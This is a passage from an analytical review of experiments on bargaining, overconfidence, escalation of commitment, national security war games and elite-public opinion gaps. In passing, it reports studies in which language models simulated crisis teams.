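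(pA − cA) + (pB − cB) ≤ 1, or pA + pB ≤ 1 + cA + cB.

If both sides hold the same view of the contest, pA + pB = 1 and the condition always holds. The range of acceptable deals is then cA + cB wide. Optimism on both sides narrows that range, as this example with costs of 0.15 each shows.

| Each side's belief that it will win | Smallest share each will accept | Acceptable deals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | Any that gives each side 35 to 65 percent |
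| 0.65 | 0.50 | Only an equal split |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | None |

If each side puts its chance of winning at 0.7, the sum of 1.4 exceeds the limit of 1.3. Each side insists on 55 percent of the prize, so the contest goes ahead. If their true chances are equal, each has overestimated its chances by only 20 points, but each can expect just 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 from the contest, much less than the half it could have had by agreement. If the contest cost each side 0.20 instead, the limit would rise to 1.4 and an equal split would be just acceptable.

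Even when the condition holds, the two sides may fail to reach a deal, because each has a reason to exaggerate its chances in order to get a larger share and may not trust the other to keep its word. A sum above 1 does not prove that either side is irrational, because each may have secret information about its own strengths.

The results of Friedman's survey don't belong in this formula, because calibration on factual statements does not measure what people believe about winning, and too much certainty need not make both sides optimistic. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 70 percent, but both sides are too certain and put it at 90 percent. A then puts its own chance at 0.9, and B puts its own at 0.1. Both are badly calibrated, but their beliefs still add up to 1, so a deal is possible. Errors prevent a deal only when they push the sum of the two beliefs above the limit. One side's optimism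 can be enough. If A puts its chance at 0.9 when it is really 0.5, and B correctly puts its own at 0.5, the sum is 1.4, which is above the limit of 1.3 when each side's costs are 0.15.

The bias towards false positives is more relevant, because it could lead each side to say yes when it asks whether it would win. If the bias were as large as in the survey, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning would add up to 1.1. That would rule out a deal only if their combined costs were less than 10 percent of the prize. National pride or wishful thinking might make the bias larger when officials judge their own country's chances, but the survey did not measure this.

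In *Overconfidence in Wargames*, Dominic Johnson and colleagues (2006) directly studied beliefs about winning. Volunteers, not officials or officers, led rival countries in a simulated crisis. Before the game, they predicted how they would rank against the other players. On average they expected to do better than the average player, which is impossible for the group as a whole, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. The experimenters did not assign confidence at random, so some players may have expected to do well because they already planned to be aggressive.

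Men in the war game were more overconfident than women and attacked more often, whereas Friedman found no significant difference between men and women in calibration. The samples are too different for a firm comparison, but the contrast is another reason to treat excessive certainty about facts and excessive faith in one's own success as separate problems.

### How far negotiators move towards new evidence

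Mistaken beliefs do less damage if people correct them when better information arrives. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference (COP21). More than half were climate negotiators, and eight were heads of delegations. Few other experiments have reached so many people during an international negotiation.

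The policymakers divided 100 percent probability among four ranges of global warming by 2100, then revised their estimates after seeing climate model forecasts. On average, they moved towards the forecasts but gave them less weight than their own earlier beliefs. For example, if a negotiator initially put the chance of warming in the highest range at 20 percent and the models implied 60 percent, equal weighting would give a new estimate of 40 percent. A typical policymaker would have ended up below that.

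When the researchers repeated the experiment with European MBA students, who started with similar beliefs, the students' beliefs moved closer to the models' forecasts than the policymakers' had. The policymakers may have trusted their own knowledge of climate policy more, which would be sensible if they had good independent grounds for their beliefs. They may also have heard so many forecasts already that one more seemed to add little.

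The format of the information affected the policymakers but not the students. Policymakers changed their views more when they saw individual models' estimates alongside a statistical range, perhaps because they could see that the range summarized many forecasts. A technical body that advises negotiators may therefore persuade them more easily if it also shows the separate estimates. Testing its charts on students would not have revealed this.

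The experiment concerned a scientific forecast that no opponent had influenced. Negotiators may be even slower to accept evidence about a rival, who could have reason to mislead them.

### Status and the refusal to give up

Past losses, as well as beliefs, can keep a contest going. Leaders who have already lost money or soldiers may continue because they don't want those losses to be for nothing. Money that nobody can recover is a sunk cost, and a rational decision maker ignores it. Spending another $100 million to bring in only $60 million is a mistake whether the project has already cost $1 million or $1 billion. Psychologists call the tendency to continue anyway "escalation of commitment."

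In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, Renshon (2015) tested whether the fear of losing status makes this worse. He recruited 77 people from a Harvard program for senior US officials and military officers, many of them candidates for promotion to general or admiral, and 64 people from the Boston area who resembled them in age, education and similar respects. Some participants imagined and described how they could lose status among their colleagues. Others wrote about gaining status or about a typical day.

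Everyone then played the Island Game. Each participant controlled half of an island and had 100 units of soldiers, with each unit worth 10 cents. On each turn they could stop and cash in their remaining units, or spend up to 15 units to try to capture more of the island. Capturing all of it would have earned $200, but the game was a losing one, and Renshon measured how much people spent before they gave up.

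Participants who had written about losing status spent more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Less powerful participants wasted considerably more money after thinking about losing status, whereas powerful ones were largely unaffected. This pattern held whether Renshon defined power by membership of the Harvard program, by how many people someone had managed, or by how powerful they felt.

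The three measures of power overlap, so they are not three independent tests. The 141 participants were split into six groups of about 23, so a difference between subgroups is weak evidence. Power also came with participants' careers, so Renshon could not assign it at random. Still, the result does not support the common idea that powerful people are especially prone to keep putting money into a failing investment when their standing is at risk. National leaders may react differently when they fear for their country's status or their own office rather than for the respect of colleagues.

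### Legislators and a failing program

Politicians did worse than citizens in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study by some of the researchers who had politicians play the ultimatum game. The researchers interviewed 382 legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel and gave 4,415 citizens the same task online. In the task, as described in the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, a government program had lent $500 million to small businesses and was supposed to get all of it back, but was $50 million short in one version and $200 million short in another. The department in charge asked for another $100 million to extend the program and predicted that the extension would recover both the shortfall and the new money.

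| | Legislators who would extend | Citizens who would extend |
|---|---|---|
| All three countries | 84% | 71% |
| Belgium | 85% | 69% |
| Canada | 75% | 60% |
| Israel | 90% | 84% |
| Shortfall of $50 million | 86% | 72% |
| Shortfall of $200 million | 81% | 70% |

Sheffer and colleagues conclude that legislators are more prone to escalate. Sheffer and Loewen suggest in *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018) that this tendency helps explain why governments persist with obsolete building projects and costly wars.

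The experiment is weaker evidence of a sunk-cost error than this suggests. If past losses themselves drove the decision, larger losses should have increased support for the extension, but support was slightly, though not significantly, lower when the shortfall was larger. Voting for the extension could also be reasonable, because anyone who believed the department's forecast would expect $100 million to return $150 million or $300 million. Legislators may trust such forecasts more than citizens do, which would be overconfidence in the plan rather than a refusal to accept a loss. Asking participants to fund a new program with the same expected returns would help separate these explanations.

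The researchers expected public scrutiny to matter too, so they told some participants that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote. This did not significantly change the legislators' decisions.

An earlier round of the study gives clearer evidence about losses. It used a well-known problem in which people respond to a deadly disease by choosing either a certain result or a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the question described the results as lives saved, 41 percent of 154 legislators chose the gamble, compared with 80 percent when it described the same results as deaths. The figures for citizens were 36 and 71 percent. Legislators were at least as willing as citizens to gamble when they thought in terms of losses. An official who sees a treaty limit as giving up something the country already has may prefer to gamble on a contest,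 while one who sees it as avoiding a future expense may prefer the limit.

Legislators also tended more than citizens to stick with whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. This habit favors continuing the competition before an agreement exists, but may help protect the agreement once it is in force.

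## Crisis simulations played by national security experts

In a crisis simulation, also called a war game or political-military game, players act as the leaders of a country in an invented crisis, which does not have to involve war, and decide together what the country should do. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) defines war games by four features: human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and consequences that give players a reason to choose carefully.

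### No payoffs and no equilibrium

A typical game begins with a briefing. The players then split into teams, take roles such as head of state or minister of defense, argue about what to do, and write a plan. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs such games, told The Record that they resemble a National Security Council sitting around a table. The organizers control the scenario and the rules, but not what team members say to one another.

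Players in a crisis simulation decide for themselves how much a lost province or a destroyed city matters, whereas in a matrix game the experimenter sets the payoffs. Without fixed payoffs, researchers cannot calculate a single equilibrium or count departures from it, but they can compare teams that faced different versions of a crisis and study the reasons players gave.

Restraint in these games also differs from cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates in a single-round dilemma gives up points, whereas a team that decides against a nuclear attack may do so only because it expects retaliation.

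### Nuclear decisions in Cold War games

American officials and military officers played many crisis simulations during the Cold War. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied the records of 26 of them, held between 1958 and 1972. The players discussed the reasons for their decisions afterwards, and the government has been more willing to release records of these discussions than records of real nuclear decisions.

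The players decided against launching nuclear attacks. Pauly searched the records of the games for five kinds of reasons for this decision, and Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, lists how many games contained each.

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games |
|---|---|
| Deterrence (fear of retaliation) | 12 |
| Practicality (no military need for them) | 9 |
| Reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
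| Precedent | 1 |

Players gave deterrence as their only reason in five games and practicality as their only reason in one. They always gave the other three reasons alongside another, so the records cannot show whether concern for reputation or ethics would have been enough without the fear of retaliation.

A purely selfish player could have given most of these reasons, so the games do not show that officials are kinder than game theory assumes. But the officials did doubt that nuclear weapons would achieve anything. The designers of one game, DETEX, tried to make small nuclear weapons look attractive and low in risk, but the American team still did not see how using them would deter further attacks. In a 1972 game, players complained that nobody could assure them a nuclear strike would not escalate the conflict.

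Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. He also points out that players' restraint is informative only if the scenario gave them some reason to use nuclear weapons. Pauly's appendix describes one game only as a "Poland crisis." If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which NATO did not intervene, nobody would have expected a nuclear attack.

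Senior players cannot always contain a crisis. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* discusses a New York Times account of a classified 1983 game, held eleven years after the last one Pauly studied. The secretary of defense took part, and the fighting escalated to nuclear war much faster than the players had expected.

### A crisis with randomly varied conditions

The Cold War games differed in so many ways that researchers cannot tell what made players more or less restrained. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer instead ran the same game with 580 people in 115 teams, at locations including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Thailand. Many players were not national security experts. Just over half had at least 15 years of professional experience, 27 percent had worked in government and 16 percent had nuclear expertise, while 18 percent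 were students or in entry-level jobs.

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State." In the first scenario, an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbor, "Other State," stirs up an uprising in a border region and takes control of it. In the second, Other State invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. The teams chose from sixteen actions and explained their plans in writing.

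The researchers randomly varied whether each team had a cyberattack against the networks that Other State used to control its nuclear weapons. The attack would probably stop Other State from launching those weapons for a time. The researchers also randomly varied whether the team learned that Other State had such a cyberattack against the team's own networks.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
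|---|---|---|
| Had a cyberattack, not vulnerable to one | 41% | 21% |
| Had a cyberattack and was vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent did and 81 percent put their nuclear forces on alert. If the four groups were about the same size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons. If having a cyberattack made no difference, the chance that all nine would be teams with one is below 1 percent. The gap between 21 and 11 percent is only about three teams and could easily be luck.

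Players on vulnerable teams mostly said that the threat had made them more cautious. Many scholars had expected vulnerability to be the greater danger, because a government that fears losing control of its weapons might use them while it can. Schneider and colleagues attribute the other teams' aggression to overconfidence. They had described the cyberattack and the vulnerability in almost the same words, including the same doubts about how long the effect would last, yet players tended to trust their own weapon and play down the threat from the other side's. Some of this confidence was reasonable, since the briefing said that the attack would probably work. Better evidence of overconfidence is that, in the second scenario, more than 30 percent of the teams without such a weapon included one in their plans anyway.

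The cyberattack also encouraged other kinds of attack. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on the cyberattack, and 19 of those combined it with other means, such as air strikes.

To make sure they could still retaliate, many vulnerable teams let lower-ranking commanders decide on a nuclear launch, or automated the decision. One team instructed commanders to launch if Other State used nuclear weapons against the country or attacked the control system. These measures do not count as nuclear use in the table, but they would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

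Players were thus restrained about nuclear weapons, but not about cyberattacks on the systems that control them. In the first scenario, teams with a cyberattack used it about half as often if they were vulnerable to one themselves. This caution had disappeared by the second scenario, when 92 percent of the vulnerable teams used the cyberattack, compared with 82 percent of the others. Many players considered the cyberattack less escalatory because Other State might not discover who had launched it. A mutual threat may therefore do little to restrain hidden attacks once a crisis becomes serious.

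Group discussion restrained at least some of the more aggressive players. One head of state who pushed for a nuclear attack reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team. By contrast, a single competitive member often swayed the group in the student prisoner's dilemmas described earlier.

### Experts in a crisis near Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia played in 48 teams as senior advisers to the US president. In the scenario, small Chinese militia boats were crowding an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and the group's commander wanted permission to use a new AI-enabled defense system. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, protect the ships and avoid escalation.

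In the first move, each team recommended when the ships could fire and how much the AI system could decide. The researchers randomly varied the system's accuracy and how well its crew was trained. By the second move, the system had fired on militia boats and killed many of the people aboard, whatever the team had recommended. Some teams then heard that China was calling for calm and had withdrawn its boats. Others heard that China was taking control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan, and that its leader had privately said the time was ripe for reunification.

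China's behavior affected what the experts recommended, but the accuracy of the system and the training of its crew had no significant effect. The experts gave much the same orders to a system that misjudged 15 to 30 percent of threats as to one that misjudged 1 to 5 percent. But each side of the comparison had only about 24 teams, so the experiment could have missed a large effect. If half of the teams would normally choose an action, accuracy would have had to change that share by nearly 30 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

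Teams were fairly consistent from one move to the next. Those that made an aggressive choice in the first move had a 94 percent probability of making another in the second, compared with 65 percent for those that had chosen to de-escalate. The 65 percent figure looks high partly because the researchers counted only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory in the second move, and counted gathering intelligence and deterring an attack as aggressive. A team that combined diplomacy with more intelligence gathering would therefore have counted as aggressive.

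Lamparth and colleagues also had three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate teams of experts in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. But the simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Developers have long since replaced these early models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

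The idea of replacing human players with computers is decades old. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) contrasts the games that people played in person at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s with the computer-based games that followed. Lamparth and colleagues cite this history as evidence that computer models played more "rationally" than people but used nuclear weapons more.

Researchers have since put newer models into simulated nuclear crises. Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that alarming headlines followed. A game played only by models cannot show whether they are more aggressive than officials, because that comparison requires experts to play the same scenario under the same rules.

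### What restraint in a game can show

Players in a war game know that their decisions won't kill anyone. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, calls it a leap to assume that officials would think the same way if millions of lives were at risk. The bias could go in either direction. Players may be reckless because the losses are imaginary, in which case real leaders would be even more restrained. But players also don't face the exhaustion, fear and public anger that might push a real government to retaliate.

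Players may also be performing for their colleagues, since an officer could look reckless for recommending a nuclear strike or weak for recommending giving way. Some of this pressure is realistic, because real advisers have an audience too. In individual surveys from Schneider and colleagues' game, many players said they showed restraint because they wanted to avoid nuclear war, the same reason their teams had given.

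Organizers can also influence the result. In many games, staff called adjudicators decide what happens when the two sides' moves conflict. Tecott warns that they often work in a hurry and sometimes steer the game towards the lesson they want to teach. Schneider and colleagues avoided this problem by having neither adjudicators nor a live opponent, and Lamparth and colleagues avoided it by giving every team the same accident. This made the teams easier to compare, but players never saw the consequences of their own choices. Seeing those consequences is one of the features that are supposed to make war games realistic.

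*Politically unthinkable* argues that nuclear scenarios should include the political obstacles to using nuclear weapons. A scenario that leaves them out may make nuclear use look easier than it would be.

The main advantage of these games is that players have to argue out a decision with colleagues, much as officials do at work. Most players also seem to take the task seriously. *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965) received responses from 82 of the 148 people who had played in MIT's games, and almost two thirds of the respondents described their involvement as intense or extreme. According to Ludvik, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked during the Cuban Missile Crisis that the crisis showed how realistic Thomas Schelling's games were.

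Barringer and Whaley also found that players tend to keep their own assumptions about the world even when the scenario calls for new ones. A game may therefore better show how officials would reason in a crisis today than how they would respond once the world had changed.

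## Whether elites respond differently from the public

If only experts play a crisis game, the results cannot show whether their expertise made a difference, because students might have made the same decisions. A paired experiment tests this by having elites and ordinary citizens follow the same procedure.

Paired experiments can test whether elites and citizens hold different views, and whether a treatment, meaning whatever the researchers vary at random, affects them differently. Peez, in *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, examined both questions for US sanctions on Russia in the winter after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The study surveyed 253 executive branch staff and 1,004 members of the public, some of whom first read that 80 percent of Americans wanted to increase the sanctions.

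| Support for increasing sanctions | Without the poll | With the poll | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive branch staff | 68.0% | 76.3% | +8.3 points |
| Public | 54.8% | 70.4% | +15.6 points |

The staff favored sanctions more than the public to begin with, but the poll moved them only about half as much. This may be partly because fewer staff were left to persuade. Among people who did not already support more sanctions, the poll persuaded about 26 percent of the staff and 35 percent of the public. Peez and Bethke (2023) mention this ceiling effect in *Does Public Opinion on Foreign Policy Affect Elite Preferences?* and add that earlier exposure to the issue may have weakened the staff's response.

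### What 162 comparisons found

*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) combined 162 paired treatments from 26 studies. The studies compared elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers with members of the public or convenience samples such as students. They included Renshon's Island Game and the Knesset experiment on costly signals.

The effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on the comparison group in 39 of 162 tests, or 24 percent. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 162 tests would produce about eight significant results by chance, on average, even if the groups never differed. Kertzer therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among significant results, which left 19 differences, or 11.7 percent.

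Kertzer also compared the views of elites and the public on 1,504 foreign policy questions from surveys between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographic differences, the range was 0.76 to 0.90. He concludes that many gaps in attitudes come from basic demographic differences, such as education and age, rather than from elites' expertise.

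Officials and the public can differ in their views because officials are more educated, even if expertise has no effect. Suppose 70 percent of college graduates and 50 percent of other people support a treaty, and officials support it at the same rates as other people with the same education. If 95 percent of officials and 40 percent of the public are graduates, 69 percent of officials will support the treaty but only 58 percent of the public, a gap of 11 points.

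Demographic differences do not explain every gap between elites and the public. Weakliem (2023) found that American elites have long considered controlling illegal immigration a less important foreign policy goal than the public does, and that demographics account for only a small part of the difference. Figures adjusted for demographics can also mislead anyone trying to predict a negotiation. The unadjusted figures are the relevant ones, because the officials negotiating will have the education and background that the adjustment controls for.

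### What the replication changed

In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) went back to the original studies and removed 23 treatments they considered unsuitable. Twelve came from an experiment on newspaper opinion pieces, where the original researchers had used unrelated issues as placebos, expecting no effect. Guntermann and Lenz then merged similar treatments from the same study to reduce the noise in small samples.

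| Comparisons | Number | Differed before correction | Differed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's | 162 | 24% | 12% |
| Without unsuitable treatments | 139 | 26% | 12% |
| Similar treatments merged | 90 | 36% | 23% |
| Only those that moved the public | 28 | 46% | 43% |
| Only those that moved elites | 30 | 63% | 63% |

They concluded that Kertzer's main finding still held, since most comparisons showed no significant difference. However, few of the treatments had a significant effect on either group. When a treatment has almost no effect on elites or citizens, the two groups will appear to respond similarly whether or not they think alike. Where neither group responded significantly, the groups differed in only 7 percent of comparisons. The researchers had reported checking whether participants noticed the treatment for only 13 of the 139 treatments, so some participants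 may not have been paying attention.

The 63 percent in the last row is probably too high. In a small elite sample, the estimated effect has to be large to be statistically significant, so choosing only significant effects favors those overestimated by chance. These overestimates will seem to differ from the public's response. Choosing treatments that affected the public should cause less of this bias, because public samples are usually larger, but 28 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

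On views, Guntermann and Lenz's results were closer to Kertzer's. Among participants who received no treatment, elites' and citizens' answers correlated at 0.87, even without demographic adjustment and on topics beyond foreign policy. A high correlation means that the two groups rank the options similarly, but their levels of support can still differ. The correlation would be perfect even if elites were 20 points more favorable on every question.

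### Why small elite samples miss differences

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Suppose a paired experiment includes nE elites and nP citizens, half of each group receives the treatment, and about half of the participants answer yes. The standard error of the difference between the two treatment effects is then roughly

√(1/nE + 1/nP).

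With 100 elites and 1,000 citizens, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' treatment effects is √(0.01 + 0.001) = 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points. The difference must be at least 1.96 times the standard error, or about 21 points, to be significant at the 5 percent level. The table shows the power of such experiments when the treatment effect among 1,000 citizens is 20 points.

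| Number of elites | Power if elites respond half as much | Power if elites do not respond at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 28% |
| 100 | 16% | 48% |
| 250 | 29% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 99% |

Many elite studies have about 100 participants or fewer. Even if elites ignored the treatment completely, an experiment of that size would fail more than half the time to detect the difference between their response and the public's. Recruiting more citizens hardly helps, because with 100 elites the standard error of that difference cannot fall below 10 points.

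Kertzer's meta-analysis found 39 significant differences between elites and the public across 162 treatments, before correction. If elites had responded half as strongly as the public to every treatment, and each experiment had the power of the one with 100 elites, only about 26 differences would have been significant. His result is therefore compatible with small differences in almost every case, as well as with no difference in most cases.

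Sample size is not the whole explanation, though. When Guntermann and Lenz kept only studies with more than 50 elites, 26 percent of comparisons differed after correction, close to the 23 percent for all merged comparisons. But a study with 60 or 100 elites still has little statistical power.

A margin of error is more informative than saying only that two groups did not differ significantly. In Peez's sanctions experiment, seeing the poll changed the staff's responses by 7.3 points less than the public's. If half of each group saw the poll, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the staff could have been anywhere from about 20 points less responsive than the public to about 5 points more responsive.

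### Officers and students

The best-known evidence that elites decide differently comes from Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), who compared military officers with students in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World* and concluded that using students to represent national security officials can bias results. An earlier technical report by the same team, *Decision Making Under Conditions of Uncertainty* (Vedlitz, Mintz and colleagues, 2005), describes the experiment in more detail.

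Fifty officers at the US National Defense University and 46 undergraduates in Milwaukee chose between three counterterrorism technologies and doing nothing. A computer display had twelve boxes, each rating one of the four options on military, economic or political grounds. Participants could open as many boxes as they liked before choosing, and the program recorded the order.

Doing nothing had the highest total rating, but only four of the officers chose it, compared with sixteen of the students. The officers opened about nine boxes on average and the students about eleven. The officers were more likely to settle for an option that was good enough instead of looking for the best one (82 against 60 percent). They were also more likely to search in a way that suggests a bad rating on one criterion could rule an option out, whatever its other ratings (36 against 15 percent).

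Most of these results concern what the two groups chose and how they searched, not how a treatment changed their behavior, so they do not contradict the meta-analysis. The exception is the effect of uncertainty. The researchers told some participants that the technologies would probably work and others that this was very uncertain. Uncertainty made the officers more likely to study one option at a time and the students more likely to compare all the options on one criterion at a time. Predicting the officers' response from the students' would therefore have given the wrong direction, although the effect on the students fell just short of statistical significance.

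The officers were mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels, so they differed from the undergraduates in age as well as military training, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Vedlitz and colleagues suggest that officers learn to act quickly, or that people with budget experience do not turn down money. Mintz and colleagues add that students might still represent the public, but they did not test this because the experiment included no sample of the public.

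### Stronger preferences at the State Department

In *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, Scholten and Zhirkov (2025) compared 147 employees of the US State Department with 985 members of the public. Each participant saw six pairs of invented countries and, for each pair, chose the country against which military action would be more justified. The countries varied at random in political system, main religion, military strength, trade with the United States, and US ally status. The reason for the attack also varied at random.

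Both groups were less willing to justify attacks on democracies and allies, but almost all the effects were larger among the State Department employees. A high volume of trade also made the employees less willing to attack. Taken together, the differences between the groups were very unlikely to be due to chance. Each person made six decisions, which gave the experiment more statistical power than a single question would have.

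Differences in education and ethnocentrism (the tendency to judge other groups by the standards of one's own) also explain part of this gap. All of the employees had college degrees, compared with 46 percent of the public, and they were less ethnocentric. Members of the public with these characteristics were also more reluctant to attack democracies.

Another possible explanation is that the employees only seemed to have stronger preferences because they read more carefully than the citizens. If three in ten citizens had clicked at random, a true effect of 20 points would have appeared as 14, and every other effect would have shrunk in the same proportion. The employees had also responded to an advertisement on LinkedIn, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

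If the result holds, surveys of the public can identify what officials care about but will underestimate how much they care. A scholar who found a weak public preference for sparing democracies might wrongly conclude that it was too weak to affect policy.

### How elites misjudge the public

Officials also have to guess what voters will accept. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer and four co-authors compared the views of 13,687 Americans with what 4,852 foreign policy elites thought the public believed. They used seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 24 questions. The elites came from the executive branch and Congress, but also from universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups.

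The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. On average, 80 percent of them underestimated support for policies that increased US involvement in the world, and 93 percent overestimated support for policies that reduced it. In 2004, for example, 80 percent underestimated how many Americans wanted to join the International Criminal Court. Across the 24 questions, their estimates had almost no correlation with actual opinion (0.06).

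Even elites who favored an internationalist policy themselves underestimated how many citizens agreed with them. They seem to have relied on a stereotype of the public rather than assuming, as people often do, that others shared their views.

In 2018 the researchers also ran a paired experiment about sending US forces to repel an invasion in Africa. NATO's endorsement raised the public's support by 19 points, but elites' estimates of that support rose by only 4 points. Ordinary citizens also underestimated public support for the mission, but by about 15 points less than elites did. Elites' own support responded to NATO's position about as much as the public's did.

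A leader who underestimates public support for an agreement may give up on one that voters would accept. Suppose 60 percent of voters would support a treaty, but the president's advisers estimate that only 40 percent would. The president may decide not to propose it, or may ask the other government for extra concessions to satisfy an opposition that is smaller than the advisers think. The other government may take these demands as a sign of bad faith.

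Leaders can have good reason to expect less support for a treaty than polls show, because opponents will campaign against it once it is proposed. Public support alone is also not enough, since the US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. The evidence comes from the United States, so elites elsewhere may hold different stereotypes.

Better information might help, since the staff who read the poll on sanctions were more supportive than the others. But with only about 250 participants, the difference in a simple comparison could be due to chance. Polls have also been widely available for decades, and the stereotype has persisted.

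### When citizens can stand in for officials

Citizens can most safely stand in for elites in research on general habits of thought. In Guntermann and Lenz's merged comparisons, elites and citizens differed before correction in 5 of the 24 cases that involved well-established psychological biases, compared with 27 of the other 66. Officials were also about as overconfident as online workers, and Knesset members interpreted costly signals much as the American public did. Findings from citizens may also apply to elites when the two groups share political motives. In five experiments, Curtis Bram found that local politicians, state legislators and the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party in power.

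Citizens' responses are a better guide to the direction of an effect on officials than to its size, as the State Department results suggest. They are less reliable for predicting how much officials will demand or which policy they will choose. Experienced elites demanded more than students or online workers in ultimatum games, and legislators were more willing than citizens to extend a failing program. Comparing officials with citizens of similar age and education can narrow such gaps, as it did in Peez's experiment, but those citizens still lack what officials learn on the job.

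Substituting students or voters for elites is riskiest when the decision depends on professional training or on beliefs that come with the role. Undergraduates were a poor guide to how officers searched for information about weapons detectors. Similarly, a survey of voters can show whether they would support an agreement, but not whether a leader would risk proposing it, because that depends on what the leader thinks voters want.

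## From laboratory games to negotiations between states

Recruiting officials instead of students removes only one of the differences between a laboratory game and a negotiation between states. In a real negotiation, the stakes are far larger, the players act for organizations, and governments choose both their negotiators and the agreements they join. These differences affect external validity, the extent to which a study's results hold for other people, stakes and settings.

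### When the money matters

LeVeck's elites bargained over $100. People who refuse $20 in such a game might still accept 20 percent of something they care about.

Steffen Andersen and colleagues tested this with 458 people in eight Indian villages for *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011). Each person played one ultimatum game, for a sum between 20 and 20,000 rupees. Proposers rarely make very low offers, so the instructions explained to them why a selfish responder would accept almost nothing. As a result, 88 percent of the offers were below 30 percent of the money. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2017), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, give the refusal rates for one version of the experiment:

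| Sum to divide | Value in wages | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rupees | 1.6 hours | 46% |
| 200 rupees | 16 hours | 36% |
| 2,000 rupees | 160 hours | 20% |
| 20,000 rupees | 1,600 hours | 0% |

According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of the study, responders refused one of 24 offers at the highest stake and more than a quarter at the second highest. With so few games at the highest stake, the true refusal rate there could be as high as about 20 percent, but the decline across the four sums is clear. Proposers offered a smaller share of the larger sums, so more generous offers cannot explain the decline. Responders probably refused less often because they had more money to lose, since 20 percent of 20,000 rupees is eight weeks' wages, compared with about 20 minutes' wages for 20 percent of 20 rupees.

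Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth found a similar pattern in Slovakia, where the stakes ranged from 2.5 to 62.5 hours' wages. Responders refused 26 percent of offers below half at the lowest stakes and 14 percent at the highest.

Proposers are much less sensitive to stakes. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 results from 3,233 participants. Higher stakes lowered the share that proposers offered by only 0.02 standard deviations in ultimatum games and by 0.14 in dictator games. Higher stakes make a generous offer more expensive, but in an ultimatum game they also increase what the proposer loses if the offer is refused, and the two effects may cancel out. However, the high stake in the typical ultimatum study was only $100.

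People are also generous with large sums. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, people promised about 20 percent of a €1,000 lottery prize to charity, a smaller share than they promised from a €5 prize.

On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two finalists played a kind of prisoner's dilemma for sums few laboratories could afford. Each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. This dilemma is weaker than the usual one, because a player whose opponent steals gets nothing either way.

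In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) found that finalists split in 53 percent of 574 such decisions, over jackpots that averaged more than £13,000. The rate was 73 percent for jackpots up to £500, fell to about 45 percent as jackpots grew, and stayed there even for sums above a year's pay. At the median jackpot of £4,300, a finalist who expected the other to split at the average rate gave up about £1,140 on average by splitting.

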